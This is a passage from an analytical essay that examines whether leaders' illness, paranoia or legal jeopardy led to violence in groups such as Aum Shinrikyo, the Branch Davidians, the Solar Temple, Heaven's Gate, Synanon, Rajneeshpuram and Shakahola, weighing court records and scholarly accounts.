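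That spring he took more than a thousand followers to the island of Ishigaki and taught that mass destruction was now inevitable and necessary. Other members were setting up laboratories for biological weapons. They released botulism in Tokyo to punish the voters, but the attack failed. The Tokyo High Court also found that Aum began arming itself much faster around the time of the election defeat, in a judgment on one of the men who later attacked the subway, published by the Courts of Japan.

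This is the best evidence in Aum's history that a leader's growing paranoia led to violence. Aum had previously killed people who threatened to expose it, but now it was trying to kill strangers. Some of Asahara's suspicions were older, however. Reader notes that from about 1987 he had blamed the world's troubles partly on conspirators who included the American government. In 1990 he began claiming that these conspirators were attacking Aum. He may have believed this, or he may have needed an excuse for a prediction that had failed in front of all his followers. Reader sees the claim as part of a habit of blaming others for Aum's failures.

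The next few years also count against a simple link between Asahara's decline and Aum's violence. In October 1990 police raided Aum's commune at Namino, in southern Japan, and arrested three of its leading members. According to Shimazono, the raid won Aum some public sympathy. Asahara met well-known public figures, and in September 1991 Aum appeared on a popular television programme, where many viewers thought it got the better of a rival religion. Shimazono describes relative calm until the autumn of 1992. He was writing in 1995, before the trials, and Reader's later chronology shows that secret weapons work continued throughout. Even so, Reader lists no new attacks on the public between the spring of 1990 and 1993, a period when Asahara faced real police action and claimed that the world was against him.

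### Imagined persecution

Reader calls Aum's belief that powerful enemies were trying to destroy it "imagined persecution". He accepts that Aum had opponents, but argues that it largely caused its own troubles with them. Aum ignored planning laws and then treated its neighbours' complaints as an attack on the truth. It cut members off from their families, who then campaigned against it.

Reader calls Majima's death a "dark secret" that increased Asahara's paranoia. Asahara had good reason to fear investigators, because after 1988 any serious inquiry by a journalist or lawyer could have led to the body, and after February 1989 to a murder. He explained the danger to his followers, and perhaps to himself, as a plot by the Japanese and American governments, the Freemasons and the Jews. If Reader is right, much of the paranoia came from the violence, although the paranoia could then lead to more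 violence.

The attacks that Aum imagined could closely resemble its own, as its claims about poison gas show. Aum began saying in the spring of 1994 that enemies were attacking its buildings with gas. By then its members had been building a sarin plant for several months, and on 9 May, on Asahara's orders, they used sarin to try to kill a lawyer who was helping people leave Aum. Asahara must have known that Aum had the gas, whatever he believed about his enemies. The story was also useful to him, because when newspapers later reported traces of sarin near the commune, Aum could say that it was the victim.

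Some followers seem to have believed Asahara. In the High Court case, the attacker's lawyers said their client had taken the reports of gas attacks at face value. After his arrest, he told a prosecutor that a policeman had injured his lip, and that he was partly relieved because the police were just as he had thought. The court took this to mean that the injury had convinced him that the police really were persecuting Aum. It could not rule out that an officer had hit him.

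By 1994 Asahara was probably choosing some victims out of suspicion. In July followers tortured and strangled a member whom he suspected of spying. In December they used the nerve agent VX to kill an employee of an Osaka company. The man's name had come up in a background check that Asahara ordered on a follower who was said to be forming a faction, and Asahara decided that the man was a spy. The Ministry of Justice does not say that either victim was about to reveal anything. Paranoia explains these deaths better than it explains the murders of Taguchi and Sakamoto.

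The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, gives paranoia a larger role. He told the writer Lawrence Shainberg that Asahara was "visionary and megalomaniacal from the beginning" and an extreme paranoid. In his view, such people can function very well while they control everything around them, and Asahara broke down when outsiders threatened that control. If so, his paranoia was a predisposing condition, and only the breakdown counts as a decline. Lifton links the breakdown to press reports about Aum in the late 1980s, but Taguchi died months before the hostile coverage of October 1989. Lifton also admits that it is hard to say when Asahara changed. His opinion is based largely on what followers told him, and he does not mention examining Asahara.

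### The two sarin attacks

Aum was in legal trouble before both attacks, first with a court and then with the police. According to Reader, the Matsumoto attack of 27 June 1994 targeted judges who were hearing a case involving Aum. It killed eight people by the Ministry of Justice's count, although older accounts give seven. At about the same time, Aum declared itself independent of Japan and set up its own government, with Asahara as its sacred ruler.

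On 28 February 1995, Aum followers kidnapped Kiyoshi Kariya, whose sister had gone into hiding because she feared Aum would take all her property. He died the next day from the drugs they gave him. The police soon suspected Aum, and on 18 March Asahara learned that they were likely to raid it. On 19 March, according to Time's *Japan's Prophet of Poison*, police in Osaka broke into an Aum office to free a student. Aum attacked the underground the next morning, targeting the station that serves police headquarters.

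The High Court judgment describes how the plan took shape on 18 March, as Asahara and his aides drove back from Tokyo in a limousine. The idea came from remarks by two of the aides. Asahara put one of them in charge, and that aide named four people who could carry it out. Asahara added a fifth and asked another passenger whether he could make the sarin. The court found that they wanted to prevent the raid by throwing central Tokyo into chaos.

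As far as anyone can tell, then, the threat of arrest triggered this attack, but Aum was already preparing one. Lifton says that Aum had planned a much larger release of sarin for that November and improvised the March attack when it heard about the raid. The threat of arrest seems to have determined the date and the target. If the police had held back, Aum might have killed many more people later in the year.

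The role of Asahara's state of mind is less clear. Reader thinks he may have been suffering some kind of mental collapse by then, and Lifton thinks he may have been psychotic. He could still choose people for a task and ask whether it was feasible, and he was right that the police were coming. But the attack was a very bad way to stop them, because it gave them far more reason to raid Aum's buildings, which they did two days later. A leader with better judgment might have seen this, but Asahara's aides might have too, and none of them is known to have objected. Reader describes senior disciples competing for Asahara's favour, even by suggesting people to kill.

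### Illness and drugs

There is better evidence that Asahara seemed ill than that he had a disease. Walliss quotes Reader's finding that followers often thought he looked ill in 1994 and that his voice sounded husky. When police arrested him on 16 May 1995, he was overweight and in poor condition, and there were rumours that he was dying of liver failure. He lived for another 23 years, until his execution in July 2018, so he was not as near death as the rumours claimed, though he may have had a milder liver disease.

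Shimazono lists Asahara's failing eyesight and "a progressive liver disease" among several possible reasons why Aum turned back towards violence in late 1992 and early 1993, but he does not say how anyone knew about the disease. He prefers another explanation, which he admits is largely conjecture: more people were leaving the communes than before, too few were replacing them, and a dramatic prophecy of war could restore the group's sense of purpose. This would explain the change of direction even if Asahara was in good health.

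Illness could still have mattered towards the end. Lifton says that in the months before the subway attack, Asahara complained of acute fever as well as gas attacks. Reader thinks the belief that he was ill added to the sense of crisis among his closest disciples. That might have made them more ready to act in 1994 and 1995, but by then Aum had been killing people for five years.

There is very little evidence about Asahara's own drug use. In 1995 the Japanese broadcaster NHK, citing members of the group, reported that he had taken LSD and had mystical experiences. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Cult Reportedly Made Lsd To Use As Weapon*, which summarised the broadcast, he ordered members to start making drugs in May 1994, and Aum gave them to thousands of recruits in the hope of producing similar experiences. This account is second-hand, and it describes him taking LSD at least once.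 There are no reports like those of Jones's slurred speech and staggering to suggest that Asahara was dependent on drugs.

### The courts and his state of mind

Asahara's behaviour became much stranger after his arrest. At a hearing in May 1996 he could still argue his case. The Los Angeles Times' *Evidence Against Cult Fabricated, Japanese Guru Testifies* reports that he complained that he had too little information about earlier hearings and denied that his sermons had prompted the Matsumoto attack. He also declared that Armageddon had ended with the assassination of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin. Lifton says that Asahara, at his trial, accused the judge of sending radiation into his brain. In time he largely stopped cooperating with the court and even his own lawyers.

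After Shoko Asahara was sentenced to death in February 2004, his lawyers argued that he was too ill to take part in an appeal. One lawyer said he had never managed to have a conversation with Asahara, who grunted, nodded or laughed as if someone else were in the room (World Wide Religious News, *Japan Cult Guru Unfit for Appeal, His Lawyer Says*). A psychiatrist named Noda agreed that Asahara was unfit but expected him to improve with a few months of treatment (World Wide Religious News, *Psychiatrist says AUM founder Asahara unfit for trial*).

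Akira Nishiyama, a psychiatrist appointed by the Tokyo High Court, reported in February 2006 that Asahara had some symptoms brought on by prison but no mental illness, and was keeping silent by choice. Haruo Akimoto, a retired University of Tokyo professor who had also met Asahara that month, told the court this was wrong, according to World Wide Religious News' *Asahara's lawyers seek open hearing with psychiatrist who examined him*. Amnesty International's *Hanging by a Thread* (2009) reports that five defence experts thought him unfit, while two doctors consulted by the prosecutor thought he could understand the proceedings.

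The High Court accepted Nishiyama's opinion and rejected the appeal in March 2006 (The Japan Times, *Asahara death sentence appeal foiled*, 2006), and the Supreme Court upheld the rejection in September (JURIST, *Japan cult leader faces hanging after losing appeal in subway gas attack*, 2006). There are reasons to doubt that the ruling settled the medical question. Amnesty International, which campaigns against the death penalty, observes that Japanese judges consistently side with the experts they appoint and that psychiatrists working for the defence often have too little time with the prisoner.

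The ruling is of limited use for judging Asahara's mind at the time of the killings. Nishiyama and the defence's experts were assessing whether he could follow an appeal after more than ten years in detention, and none of their reported findings concerns his mind in 1989 or 1995. Amnesty International also cites research showing that long isolation can cause hallucinations and delusions, so if the defence was right that he was ill, he may have become ill in his cell.

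## Was David Koresh in decline before the raid at Waco?

There is little sign that David Koresh's health or mind was getting worse before the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) raided Mount Carmel on 28 February 1993. He had been in and out of legal trouble since 1987, and he expected the government to attack him. But his wounds, his headaches and the letters that one expert thought paranoid all came after the raid. They might help explain the fire on 19 April, but not the gun battle that began the siege.

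### Legal trouble before the raid

Koresh's position mostly improved in the ten years before the raid. Born Vernon Howell, he joined the Branch Davidians in 1981 as a dyslexic school dropout with a stutter. According to the religious magazine First Things' essay *Waco*, which is sympathetic to the Davidians, he had lost the stutter within a few years and was winning converts from several countries.

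Koresh's rival for the leadership was George Roden, whose parents had led the group. In 1987 Roden dug up the coffin of a long-dead member and challenged Koresh to a contest to raise the corpse. Koresh complained to the authorities, who wanted proof, so he and seven armed followers sneaked into Mount Carmel to photograph the coffin. Roden caught them and a gunfight broke out. A jury acquitted the seven followers of attempted murder but could not reach a verdict on Koresh, and prosecutors never retried him. Roden later went to jail for sending threatening letters to a judge, and Koresh took over Mount Carmel by paying sixteen years of overdue taxes.

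Koresh came out of his most serious legal trouble stronger than before. The men who had fought beside him became the core of his "mighty men", the inner circle that enforced discipline, according to *Evaluation of the Handling of the Branch Davidian Stand-off in Waco, Texas*, a review by a former Justice Department official (Dennis, 1993). Koresh also spoke highly of Jack Harwell, a sheriff involved in the Roden case, so he did not distrust everyone in law enforcement.

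Koresh had new problems in 1992. Kiri Jewell had lived at Mount Carmel with her mother, and her father won custody of her, largely because of evidence about conditions there. Texas child-protection officials also investigated the group for nine weeks after former members complained, but found no evidence of abuse, according to First Things. This kept Koresh out of court, but it does not show that he was innocent. Former members wrote that his first wife was 14 when he married her in 1984, and he taught that only he should have sex with the women and adolescent girls.

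The ATF investigation began that May, when a delivery driver reported that a parcel for Mount Carmel had broken open and contained empty hand grenades. An agent traced $43,000 in purchases of guns, gun parts, explosive powder and other supplies. The Davidians suspected that Robert Rodriguez, an undercover agent who came to their Bible studies, was a plant. On the morning of the raid, a relative warned Koresh that something was about to happen. Koresh then told Rodriguez, "They got me once, and they'll never get me again," shook his hand and wished him luck.

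Koresh was clearly thinking about arrest that morning. But the U.S. Department of Justice says he began arming on a large scale in early 1992, before the ATF took an interest in him, so he cannot have started because he feared its investigation.

### Fear, illness and drugs

Koresh may have begun arming the group in response to a police exercise. According to a Treasury Department chronology quoted in First Things, local police trained near Mount Carmel in March 1992. Koresh reacted by calling members back from California and England and buying weapon parts, chemicals, night-vision equipment and ammunition. This is the best evidence of growing paranoia before the raid, since he seems to have taken a training exercise as a threat.

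Koresh's beliefs could also explain his alarm at police manoeuvres, even if his mind was not getting worse. He had inherited from earlier leaders the expectation that the world would soon end, and he taught that the American government was Babylon, the evil power that would attack God's people. The group had also kept an armed watch since 1989, when Roden killed a man with an axe and went to a mental institution. Members feared he would come back and attack them. Koresh's purchases then drew the attention of federal agents, so his fear helped to bring about the attack he expected.

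Koresh was also predicting a violent end before he was shot. Joyce Sparks, a Texas child-protection worker who had visited Mount Carmel, recalled him telling her there would be a "fiery" end or an "explosion" there.

There is very little evidence that Koresh was ill before the raid. During the siege, the FBI heard that he sometimes stared into space, had hallucinations or flew into sudden rages. It asked Roger Bell, of the University of Louisville's psychiatry department, whether Koresh might have a seizure disorder. Bell thought it possible, based on "very, very fragmentary information". The U.S. Department of Justice does not report who described these symptoms or when they began.

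There is no good evidence that Koresh was dependent on drugs. During the siege, an ATF spokesman mentioned drugs at Mount Carmel, which outraged the Davidians. In Frontline's *Interview Excerpts* (1995), Nizam Peerwani, the chief medical examiner, said that a broad chemical screening of the dead had found "nothing extraneous". He was speaking about the victims in general, and some bodies had yielded no samples, so his statement doesn't establish that Koresh himself tested clean. But nobody describes Koresh slurring and staggering as Jones did, and after the raid he refused even to take medicine.

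### Wounds and broken promises

Bullets hit Koresh in the side and in one hand or wrist during the raid. On 2 March, when he was supposed to surrender, followers told the FBI that he was in pain and that they were bringing him downstairs on a stretcher. The Los Angeles Times article *Cult Member Appears to Suffer Gangrene* reported in mid-March that he had complained of severe headaches and was relying on home remedies. An FBI spokesman said doctors thought he was healing normally.

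Two doctors watched a video on 11 March in which Koresh lifted his shirt to show his wound. They agreed that the wound was infected but did not threaten his life. One warned, though, that an untreated infection could spread to his major organs and kill him. In late March he stayed away from the telephone for days, and his deputy, Steve Schneider, said he was sick. But by mid-April he was well enough to preach to the negotiators for five hours without stopping.

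Koresh's wounds may have helped his standing. Lawrence Sullivan, a Harvard scholar of religion who reviewed the case for the government, noticed that Koresh's letters quoted biblical passages about the power of the messiah's hand and side, and concluded that Koresh saw his injuries as signs of strength. Jones's followers had likewise taken his illness as a sign of his devotion to them.

Koresh's promises to surrender kept changing. He first said everyone would come out once a radio station played his recorded message. The station played it on 2 March, but his followers then reported that God had told him to wait. On 19 March he said they might come out by the next evening and called this "a promise, a guarantee". Later he said they would leave after Passover, and when Passover ended he said he had to finish a book first. He repeatedly denied that he was planning suicide. One Davidian who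 left in March said the surrender on 2 March was really going to be a mass suicide with explosives, but several others who left knew of no such plan.

Either confusion or fear of prison or execution could explain this behavior. Four agents were dead and Texas had the death penalty. On 28 March Koresh told a negotiator he knew his life would be over once he was in custody. The FBI also gave him reasons to change his mind. It cut off the electricity on 12 March after two people came out, and on 21 March it removed the Davidians' vehicles and played loud music after seven more left. Schneider said twenty others would have come out if not for such measures.

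### What the FBI's experts concluded

The FBI consulted psychiatrists, psychologists and its own profilers about Koresh's state of mind. The U.S. Department of Justice sets out their opinions at length but does not mention any of the outside psychiatrists or psychologists speaking to him. Sparks had spoken to him but was not a psychiatrist. The most important assessments differed as follows.

| Expert | Evidence used | Koresh's mental state | Risk that he would choose death |
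|---|---|---|---|
| Park Dietz, psychiatrist | About 1,000 pages of background material; listening to negotiations | Antisocial and narcissistic traits, with delusions of grandeur | Possibly suicidal; would choose death over losing power |
| C. Di Giovanni, psychiatrist | Transcripts, Dietz's memos and a video | Not actively psychotic; no basis for calling his beliefs delusional | Probably not suicidal; more willing to sacrifice others |
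| Murray Miron, specialist in the psychology of language | Five letters from April | Strongly paranoid, but able to plan | Not suicidal; intended to fight |
| Joseph Krofcheck, psychiatrist, and Clinton Van Zandt, FBI profiler | The letter of 9 April | A "functional, paranoid-type psychotic" | Willing to kill and to die |
| FBI Behavioral Sciences Unit | His behaviour in negotiations | Antisocial traits | Mass suicide unlikely; might provoke police into killing him |

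Dietz warned that he could not make a formal diagnosis without examining Koresh. He thought Koresh was manipulative but also had real delusions, and he dismissed the message from God on 2 March as an excuse for breaking a promise. Di Giovanni did not think Koresh's religious beliefs were delusions, because religion rests on faith and many people had shared these beliefs for years.

Sources differ even on Krofcheck's opinion of Koresh. Dennis quotes him as calling Koresh a "functional, paranoid type personality", while the U.S. Department of Justice reports that he called Koresh "psychotic". These versions imply quite different conditions, since a paranoid personality is a lasting habit of suspicion and psychosis is a loss of contact with reality.

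Alan Stone, a Harvard psychiatrist, reviewed the evidence after the siege. In *Report and Recommendations* (1993), he argues that Koresh did not fit the diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder, and that no other diagnosis obviously fitted. Stone was struck by Koresh's need to control his followers, which he wrote "amounted to a mania".

Most of these opinions describe lasting traits, which Koresh presumably had long before the raid, so they are little help in judging whether he was getting worse. Dietz's assessment comes closest to describing a change. In early March he thought Koresh's grandiosity was stronger than his sense of persecution, because Koresh was generally friendly to the negotiators. Dietz warned that Koresh would become more dangerous if the balance shifted toward persecution. About six weeks later, Miron found "rampant, morbidly virulent paranoia" in two of the April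 letters.

This could be the shift that Dietz feared, but the evidence is weak. Miron was analysing letters full of biblical threats, not comparing Koresh with his earlier self. In another letter, written within days of the first, Koresh discussed book rights and seeing his lawyer. If he did become more paranoid, the siege may have been the cause. Stone notes that the FBI's constant noise and floodlights were the kind of stress that can cause brief hallucinations and paranoid ideas in vulnerable people.

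### The letter of 14 April

The sociologist Nancy Ammerman, who also reviewed the case for the government, thought the FBI had consulted the wrong people. In *Report to the Justice and Treasury Departments* (Ammerman, 1993), she found no evidence that the FBI's psychiatrists had experience with religious groups that demand intense commitment. She explains that a prophet keeps authority by continually reinterpreting scripture to explain events. On this view, Koresh's changes of plan were an ordinary part of his role. Dennis, by contrast, thought Koresh was making up his theology as he went along, and took his repeated excuses as a sign of manipulation.

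Two scholars of religion, Phillip Arnold and James Tabor, tried to use this flexibility to end the siege. Koresh's teaching centred on the seven seals in the Book of Revelation, whose opening brings on the end of the world. He believed the fifth was being opened at Mount Carmel. In the passage on the fifth seal, believers who have died for their faith must "rest for a little season" until others have been killed too. On a radio programme the Davidians listened to, Arnold and Tabor argued that this season could last as long as a year. They hoped Koresh would use the time to write down what he knew about the seals.

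On 14 April, the day after his Passover ended, Koresh wrote that he would explain the seals in a book. Once Arnold and Tabor had a copy, he would come out and the authorities could do their "thing with this beast". He expected the work to take about two weeks. Miron thought the letter was a ploy to gain time, though he also saw that Koresh was planning for the future, unlike a suicidal man.

Evidence suggests that Koresh meant at least part of what he wrote. In *The Siege of the Branch Davidians at Mount Carmel Center*, Wessinger (2014) found in the FBI's internal logs that the Davidians asked for typewriter ribbons that same afternoon. Early on 16 April, Koresh told a negotiator that he had finished the first seal and was working on the second. He had also signed a contract in March with a lawyer to defend him in court. The FBI sent in the typing supplies on the evening of 18 April and began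 its tear-gas operation the next morning. A Davidian who escaped the fire carried out a computer disk with an introduction, a poem and a commentary on the first seal.

The disk shows that Koresh was writing the book, but not that he would have surrendered when it was finished. He had already broken several promises, and he could have found another reason to wait. Arnold and Tabor were also judging him from a distance, since the FBI had refused to let Arnold talk to him by telephone. Still, Koresh seems to have accepted an argument based on his own beliefs and acted on it for several days, which suggests that he could still be persuaded. This doesn't prove that he was well, because a man with delusions can also act consistently with them.

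### How a diagnosis could shape the tactics

Whether Koresh was a fraud, a believer or mentally ill affected which tactics might work. If he was only pretending to be religious, enough pressure might make him surrender. If he was sincere, tanks around his home would confirm what he had prophesied. Two FBI profilers, Peter Smerick and Mark Young, explained this in a memo on 8 March. They reported a theory that his religion was "nothing more than a con", but warned that a show of force might instead make his followers more willing to die. They suggested moving back.

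The commanders did not follow this advice. Ammerman found that officials she met still thought Koresh was a sociopath who had duped his followers, and called the people inside hostages, though they had chosen to be there. On 9 March, Smerick and Young recommended that the FBI try to break Koresh's spirit. One of them told Stone they did so only because of dissatisfaction with their earlier advice. In this case, at least, the preference for pressure seems to have shaped the experts' advice.

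Calling Koresh psychotic could lead to the same tactics, since negotiating with someone who can't be reasoned with seems pointless. Krofcheck and Van Zandt concluded that only "tactical intervention" could influence whether he came out, but warned that he might respond with great violence. Attorney General Janet Reno received their analysis in the week she was considering the tear-gas plan. Wessinger asks why officials who thought Koresh was crazy would carry out an assault that could push him to fulfil his prophecies.

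Dietz's advice shows that the same diagnosis could lead to different policies. He suggested letting Koresh "discover" that it was not yet time to die, because he had not had the 140 wives his prophecy required. He also suggested undermining Koresh's leadership, for instance by using loud noise to make it harder for people inside to communicate. The FBI later played Tibetan chants and recordings of dying rabbits, against the advice of some of its own experts. Ammerman could not find out who had recommended this.

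### How much did his condition matter?

The gun battle on 28 February gives almost no support to the idea that a leader's decline sets off violence. Koresh was in legal jeopardy, but it took the form of a raid by a large force of armed agents. The raid counts both as a threat to the leader and as outside opposition, which scholars such as John Hall and David Bromley consider the main cause of violence in such groups. It is still unclear which side fired first.

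Koresh's condition could have mattered more on 19 April, when he was wounded and expected a murder charge. Stone believes that Koresh ordered the fire, and that he may have done so because the FBI's tightening ring of armoured vehicles made him feel he was losing control. On this account his personality was important, but it was the pressure on him that had changed. Dennis thinks that Koresh had planned the deaths throughout the siege and that negotiators had little chance of preventing them. Even if Dennis is right, that does not make decline the cause, because Koresh was predicting a violent end before the raid.

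Walliss, who generally gives more weight to leaders' crises than to outside opposition, calls the Branch Davidians "perhaps the exception that proves the rule". The evidence about Koresh's health and mind supports treating them as an exception. Legal jeopardy was the form of decline most likely to have mattered on the last day, since a man who expects prison or execution has less to gain by surrendering. But the murder charge he feared came from the gun battle, so it could only have helped to prolong or worsen violence that had already begun.

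## What do other groups that ended in violence show?

Koresh seems to have been in reasonable health until federal agents shot him, so his case is a poor test of how a leader's illness affects a group. Better tests are the Solar Temple, which had a gravely ill leader, and Heaven's Gate, whose leader wrongly believed he was dying. Hundreds of people also died in the Ugandan movement and, more recently, at Shakahola in Kenya, under leaders with no confirmed illness. Two American communities, Synanon and Rajneeshpuram, carried out attacks that their victims survived, and these cases help to separate a leader's condition from the actions of the people around him.

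### The Solar Temple

Joseph Di Mambro had the worst confirmed health of any leader in these cases. He had cancer, liver failure and diabetes, wore incontinence pads, and had begun to have diabetic fits. Walliss does not date these illnesses, so it is hard to say whether they came before or after the group began to think about leaving the world.

Di Mambro's credibility was failing too. He claimed to be in contact with "ascended masters", spiritual beings who appeared at the order's ceremonies along with the Holy Grail and King Arthur's sword. At one ceremony, where he claimed his daughter Emmanuelle was immaculately conceived, his wife disguised herself as an eight-foot master and pointed a sword with a battery taped to its hilt across the room. The throat of his mistress, Dominique Bellaton, then lit up because she had a small torch in her mouth.

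In 1990 Di Mambro's son, Elie, found out how the effects worked. Antonio Dutoit, the member who produced them, confirmed what Elie had found and later left the order. Elie told other members. Some decided that the tricks were a regrettable way of keeping weaker souls in the group, but many others left and wanted back the money they had invested. Late in 1993 a member who had long ignored the rumours wrote to Di Mambro that the evidence was growing and that people were calling him "no longer credible".

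Luc Jouret was a popular speaker on the New Age circuit, and his lectures on subjects such as "Love and Biology" brought the Temple many of its recruits and much of its income. In 1993 Canadian police arrested him over an attempt to buy a gun with a silencer illegally. The court fined him $1,000 and gave him a year's unsupervised probation. The sentence was light, but it ruined his reputation, and invitations to speak stopped. A member later remembered him as a "tired, tired, tired, disappointed, disillusioned person". On police wiretaps he complained constantly of tiredness and said he was eager to leave the world. The police were listening because they already suspected the group, so the recordings don't show his mood in better times.

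In the 1980s Jouret predicted an ecological catastrophe that an elect group would survive. The Temple published two books on survival in 1986 and set up farms in Canada, where it expected the upheavals to be milder. It had also always taught that the soul could escape the physical world. Walliss finds that this idea gradually displaced survivalism after Jouret's conviction, the defections and the start of international police investigations, until it became the justification for the deaths of October 1994. This change fits Jouret's despondency well, but it also fits the investigations and the loss of members, which would have made survival farms harder to run under any leader.

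The first killings look more like punishment than a dying man's last act. On 30 September 1994, members in Quebec murdered Dutoit, his wife and their three-month-old son. The Kenyan Senate's Ad Hoc Committee on Shakahola, which reviewed earlier cases abroad in its 2023 report, says that the killers drove a wooden stake through the baby's heart, apparently because the leaders thought he was the Antichrist. Dutoit was best placed to prove that Di Mambro's miracles were fake, so Di Mambro's exposure, not his cancer, explains the choice of victim.

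Both leaders, Di Mambro and Jouret, died in Switzerland a few days later, so they were already dead when another 21 members died in 1995 and 1997. The leaders' decline may have shaped the beliefs on which these members acted, but it cannot have been the immediate trigger for their deaths.

### Heaven's Gate

Heaven's Gate stayed peaceful when Bonnie Lu Nettles fell ill and died, but not when Marshall Applewhite thought he was dying. One reason for the difference is that Applewhite, as Nettles's partner, could explain her death and go on teaching, but nobody in the group had the standing to do the same for him. According to Walliss, followers faced being "shut off" from the Next Level, their name for the higher level of existence, and trapped on earth if Applewhite died before leading them there.

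Applewhite began to prepare for a smaller role as his health worsened in the early 1990s. He delegated more work to his followers, whom he called students, and talked of becoming a "professor emeritus". In another organisation this might have led to an orderly handover, but his students could not replace him as their guide to the Next Level, even if they could take over his tasks.

In a farewell statement explaining the decision, a member known as Glnody wrote that once Applewhite had gone, there would be "nothing left here on the face of the Earth for me". Glnody also feared that staying behind would damage the link to Applewhite and Nettles, and expected the other students to feel the same. The statement was meant for the public and may partly repeat what the group had agreed to say. Still, Glnody gave the leader's expected departure as the reason for dying, which is more direct evidence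 than exists for most of these groups.

The Hale-Bopp comet is another possible trigger for the suicides, besides Applewhite's supposed cancer. Astronomers discovered it in 1995, and the group took its approach in early 1997 as a sign and a date. Applewhite might have read the comet the same way if he had been healthy, since his followers had believed for years that they could leave their bodies behind. Most likely, his health made the group expect an ending soon and the comet determined the date. Two former members who had not been in the house later killed themselves to join the others, one in May 1997 and the other in February 1998. Applewhite was already dead, so their deaths, like the later ones in the Solar Temple, came from a belief that continued after the leader died.

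### The Ugandan movement

The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God had a crisis of charismatic authority, though its leaders' health had not clearly declined. They had predicted the world would end in 1992, then in 1995, and then on 31 December 1999. When that day passed, Credonia Mwerinde said the Virgin Mary had appeared again and moved the end to 17 March 2000.

This satisfied some members, but others who had sold their property and given the movement the proceeds wanted their money back. One filled a 96-page exercise book with complaints and pushed it under Mwerinde's office door. Mwerinde told the others that it contained "satanic things" and that she had burnt it. She promised that the Virgin would repay everyone, and had her priests write down the names of the discontented. According to witnesses cited by Walliss, the leaders then called them to a meeting, and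 nobody saw them again. Members who asked heard that they had moved to another of the movement's properties or that the Virgin had taken them to heaven.

The only suggestion of illness concerns Joseph Kibwetere. After the fire, several reports speculated that he had been dying of AIDS, and the Uganda Human Rights Commission mentioned this possibility. Even if he was, his health may have mattered little, since he was mainly Mwerinde's public face. Some accounts say the leaders escaped with the money. If they did, they did not intend to die with their followers, and theft or the wish to silence creditors explains the killings better than despair.

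Legal jeopardy fits a little better. The leaders could not or would not repay the money, and angry former members might have gone to the police. But this danger came from the failed prophecy, which could also have happened to healthy leaders. The evidence on this movement is thin, but it suggests that broken promises and debts triggered the violence.

### Synanon

Synanon began in California in 1958 as a community where drug addicts helped one another stay clean. Its founder, Charles Dederich, was a recovered alcoholic, and its basic rules forbade drugs, alcohol and physical violence. In the 1970s the group declared itself a religion. On 10 October 1978 two members put a rattlesnake, with its rattle removed, in the mailbox of Paul Morantz, a lawyer who had just won a $300,000 judgment against Synanon. The snake bit him, but he survived.

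Dederich was by then in obvious decline. His wife, Betty, had died in 1977, and he had started drinking again in 1978 after more than twenty years of sobriety. When police came to arrest him that December, he was so drunk that they took him away on a stretcher. In a popular version of the story, the ageing founder went back to drinking and his community went mad with him.

The order of events counts against this version, since all of the following happened before Dederich resumed drinking. He broke the rule on violence himself in 1973, when he poured a drink over a woman's head during one of the group's confrontational sessions. Staff were soon hitting teenagers whom courts had sent to Synanon for reform, and in 1975 members beat up a neighbouring rancher. In 1977 Dederich pressured the men to have vasectomies and made married couples separate and take new partners. The same year he told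 members, in a talk that Synanon recorded, that he was willing to have a lawyer's legs broken.

Alcohol may still have contributed to the attack on Morantz by making Dederich angrier or less careful about what he said in front of his followers. The lawsuit is at least as plausible a trigger, since it explains why the two men chose Morantz and why they acted that month. In 1980 Dederich pleaded no contest to conspiracy to commit murder. He received probation, partly because of his poor health, on condition that he stop running Synanon. Because there was no trial, it remained uncertain whether he had ordered this attack or whether the two followers had acted on what he had been saying for a year.

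### Rajneeshpuram

Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian guru with a large Western following, moved to the United States in 1981, and his followers built a town called Rajneeshpuram on a ranch in Oregon. He had a bad back, diabetes and asthma. Former followers claimed that he used Valium and nitrous oxide. But the most important change in his condition was his own decision, in April 1981, to stop speaking in public. For three and a half years, his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, met him daily and passed on his instructions to everyone else.

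Sheela directed the group's worst crimes during this silence. In August 1984 two county officials fell ill after drinking water her associates had contaminated with salmonella, and one nearly died. In September her associates spread the bacteria on salad bars in the nearby town of The Dalles, and 751 people became sick. The associates were testing a way to keep local people from voting in November, when Rajneesh's followers hoped to win control of the county government. Rajneeshpuram was then fighting legal challenges to its existence as a city, and the immigration service was investigating Rajneesh and many of his followers.

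It is unclear how much Rajneesh knew. He publicly accused Sheela of the poisonings in September 1985, after she had fled to Europe. Ava Avalos, a member of Sheela's circle, told investigators that when some plotters had doubts, Sheela played them a recording in which Rajneesh seemed to accept that people might have to die. Avalos said the recording was hard to hear. Prosecutors charged Rajneesh only with immigration offences, and he received a suspended sentence and left the country. Sheela pleaded guilty to crimes that included attempted murder.

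Rajneesh's withdrawal gave Sheela room to act, but it does not explain why she chose poison. The plots also continued after he began speaking again in October 1984. In 1985 some of her associates planned to murder the chief federal prosecutor in Oregon, and one of them tried to kill Rajneesh's doctor by injecting him with adrenaline. Sheela had been secretly recording conversations in Rajneesh's rooms and told her circle that the doctor meant to help him die. Whether or not this was true, it shows how a leader's health can matter to a deputy, since Sheela's power came entirely from Rajneesh and would have ended with his death.

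### Shakahola

Paul Mackenzie's case is the best recent test of the role of legal jeopardy, because the police arrested him several times before hundreds of his followers died. Mackenzie was a taxi driver in the Kenyan coastal town of Malindi and founded a church there in 2003. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Good News International Ministries Timeline* describes his early sermons as inspirational and those from around 2010 as fiery and apocalyptic. It doesn't mention Mackenzie being ill before the deaths, although his second wife died in 2017 after a period of ill health.

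Mackenzie's serious legal trouble also began in 2017. In October police raided the church, took 93 children into custody and charged him with promoting radicalisation. Courts repeatedly acquitted him for lack of evidence. Local residents destroyed one of his churches in 2018. In 2019 police arrested him for distributing films without a licence, and ABC News' *The church was named Good News* reports that the authorities also detained him briefly for calling the government's new identity numbers satanic. Later that year he announced that Christ had told him his work was complete. He closed the church, and a few hundred followers went with him to Shakahola forest, inland from Malindi.

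The prosecutions may have pushed Mackenzie into the forest, where he was harder to watch and the group became more extreme. But they did not threaten him much, since he kept going free, and Kenya's national human rights commission believes the danger came from the police doing too little. The Star's *KNCHR demands accountability over Shakahola massacre* (2024) quotes the commission's view that the 2017 arrest "should have triggered investigations" that could have saved lives. The pandemic was another influence. According to the Ad Hoc Committee on Shakahola, Mackenzie stepped up his recruiting when COVID-19 had made people anxious and uncertain.

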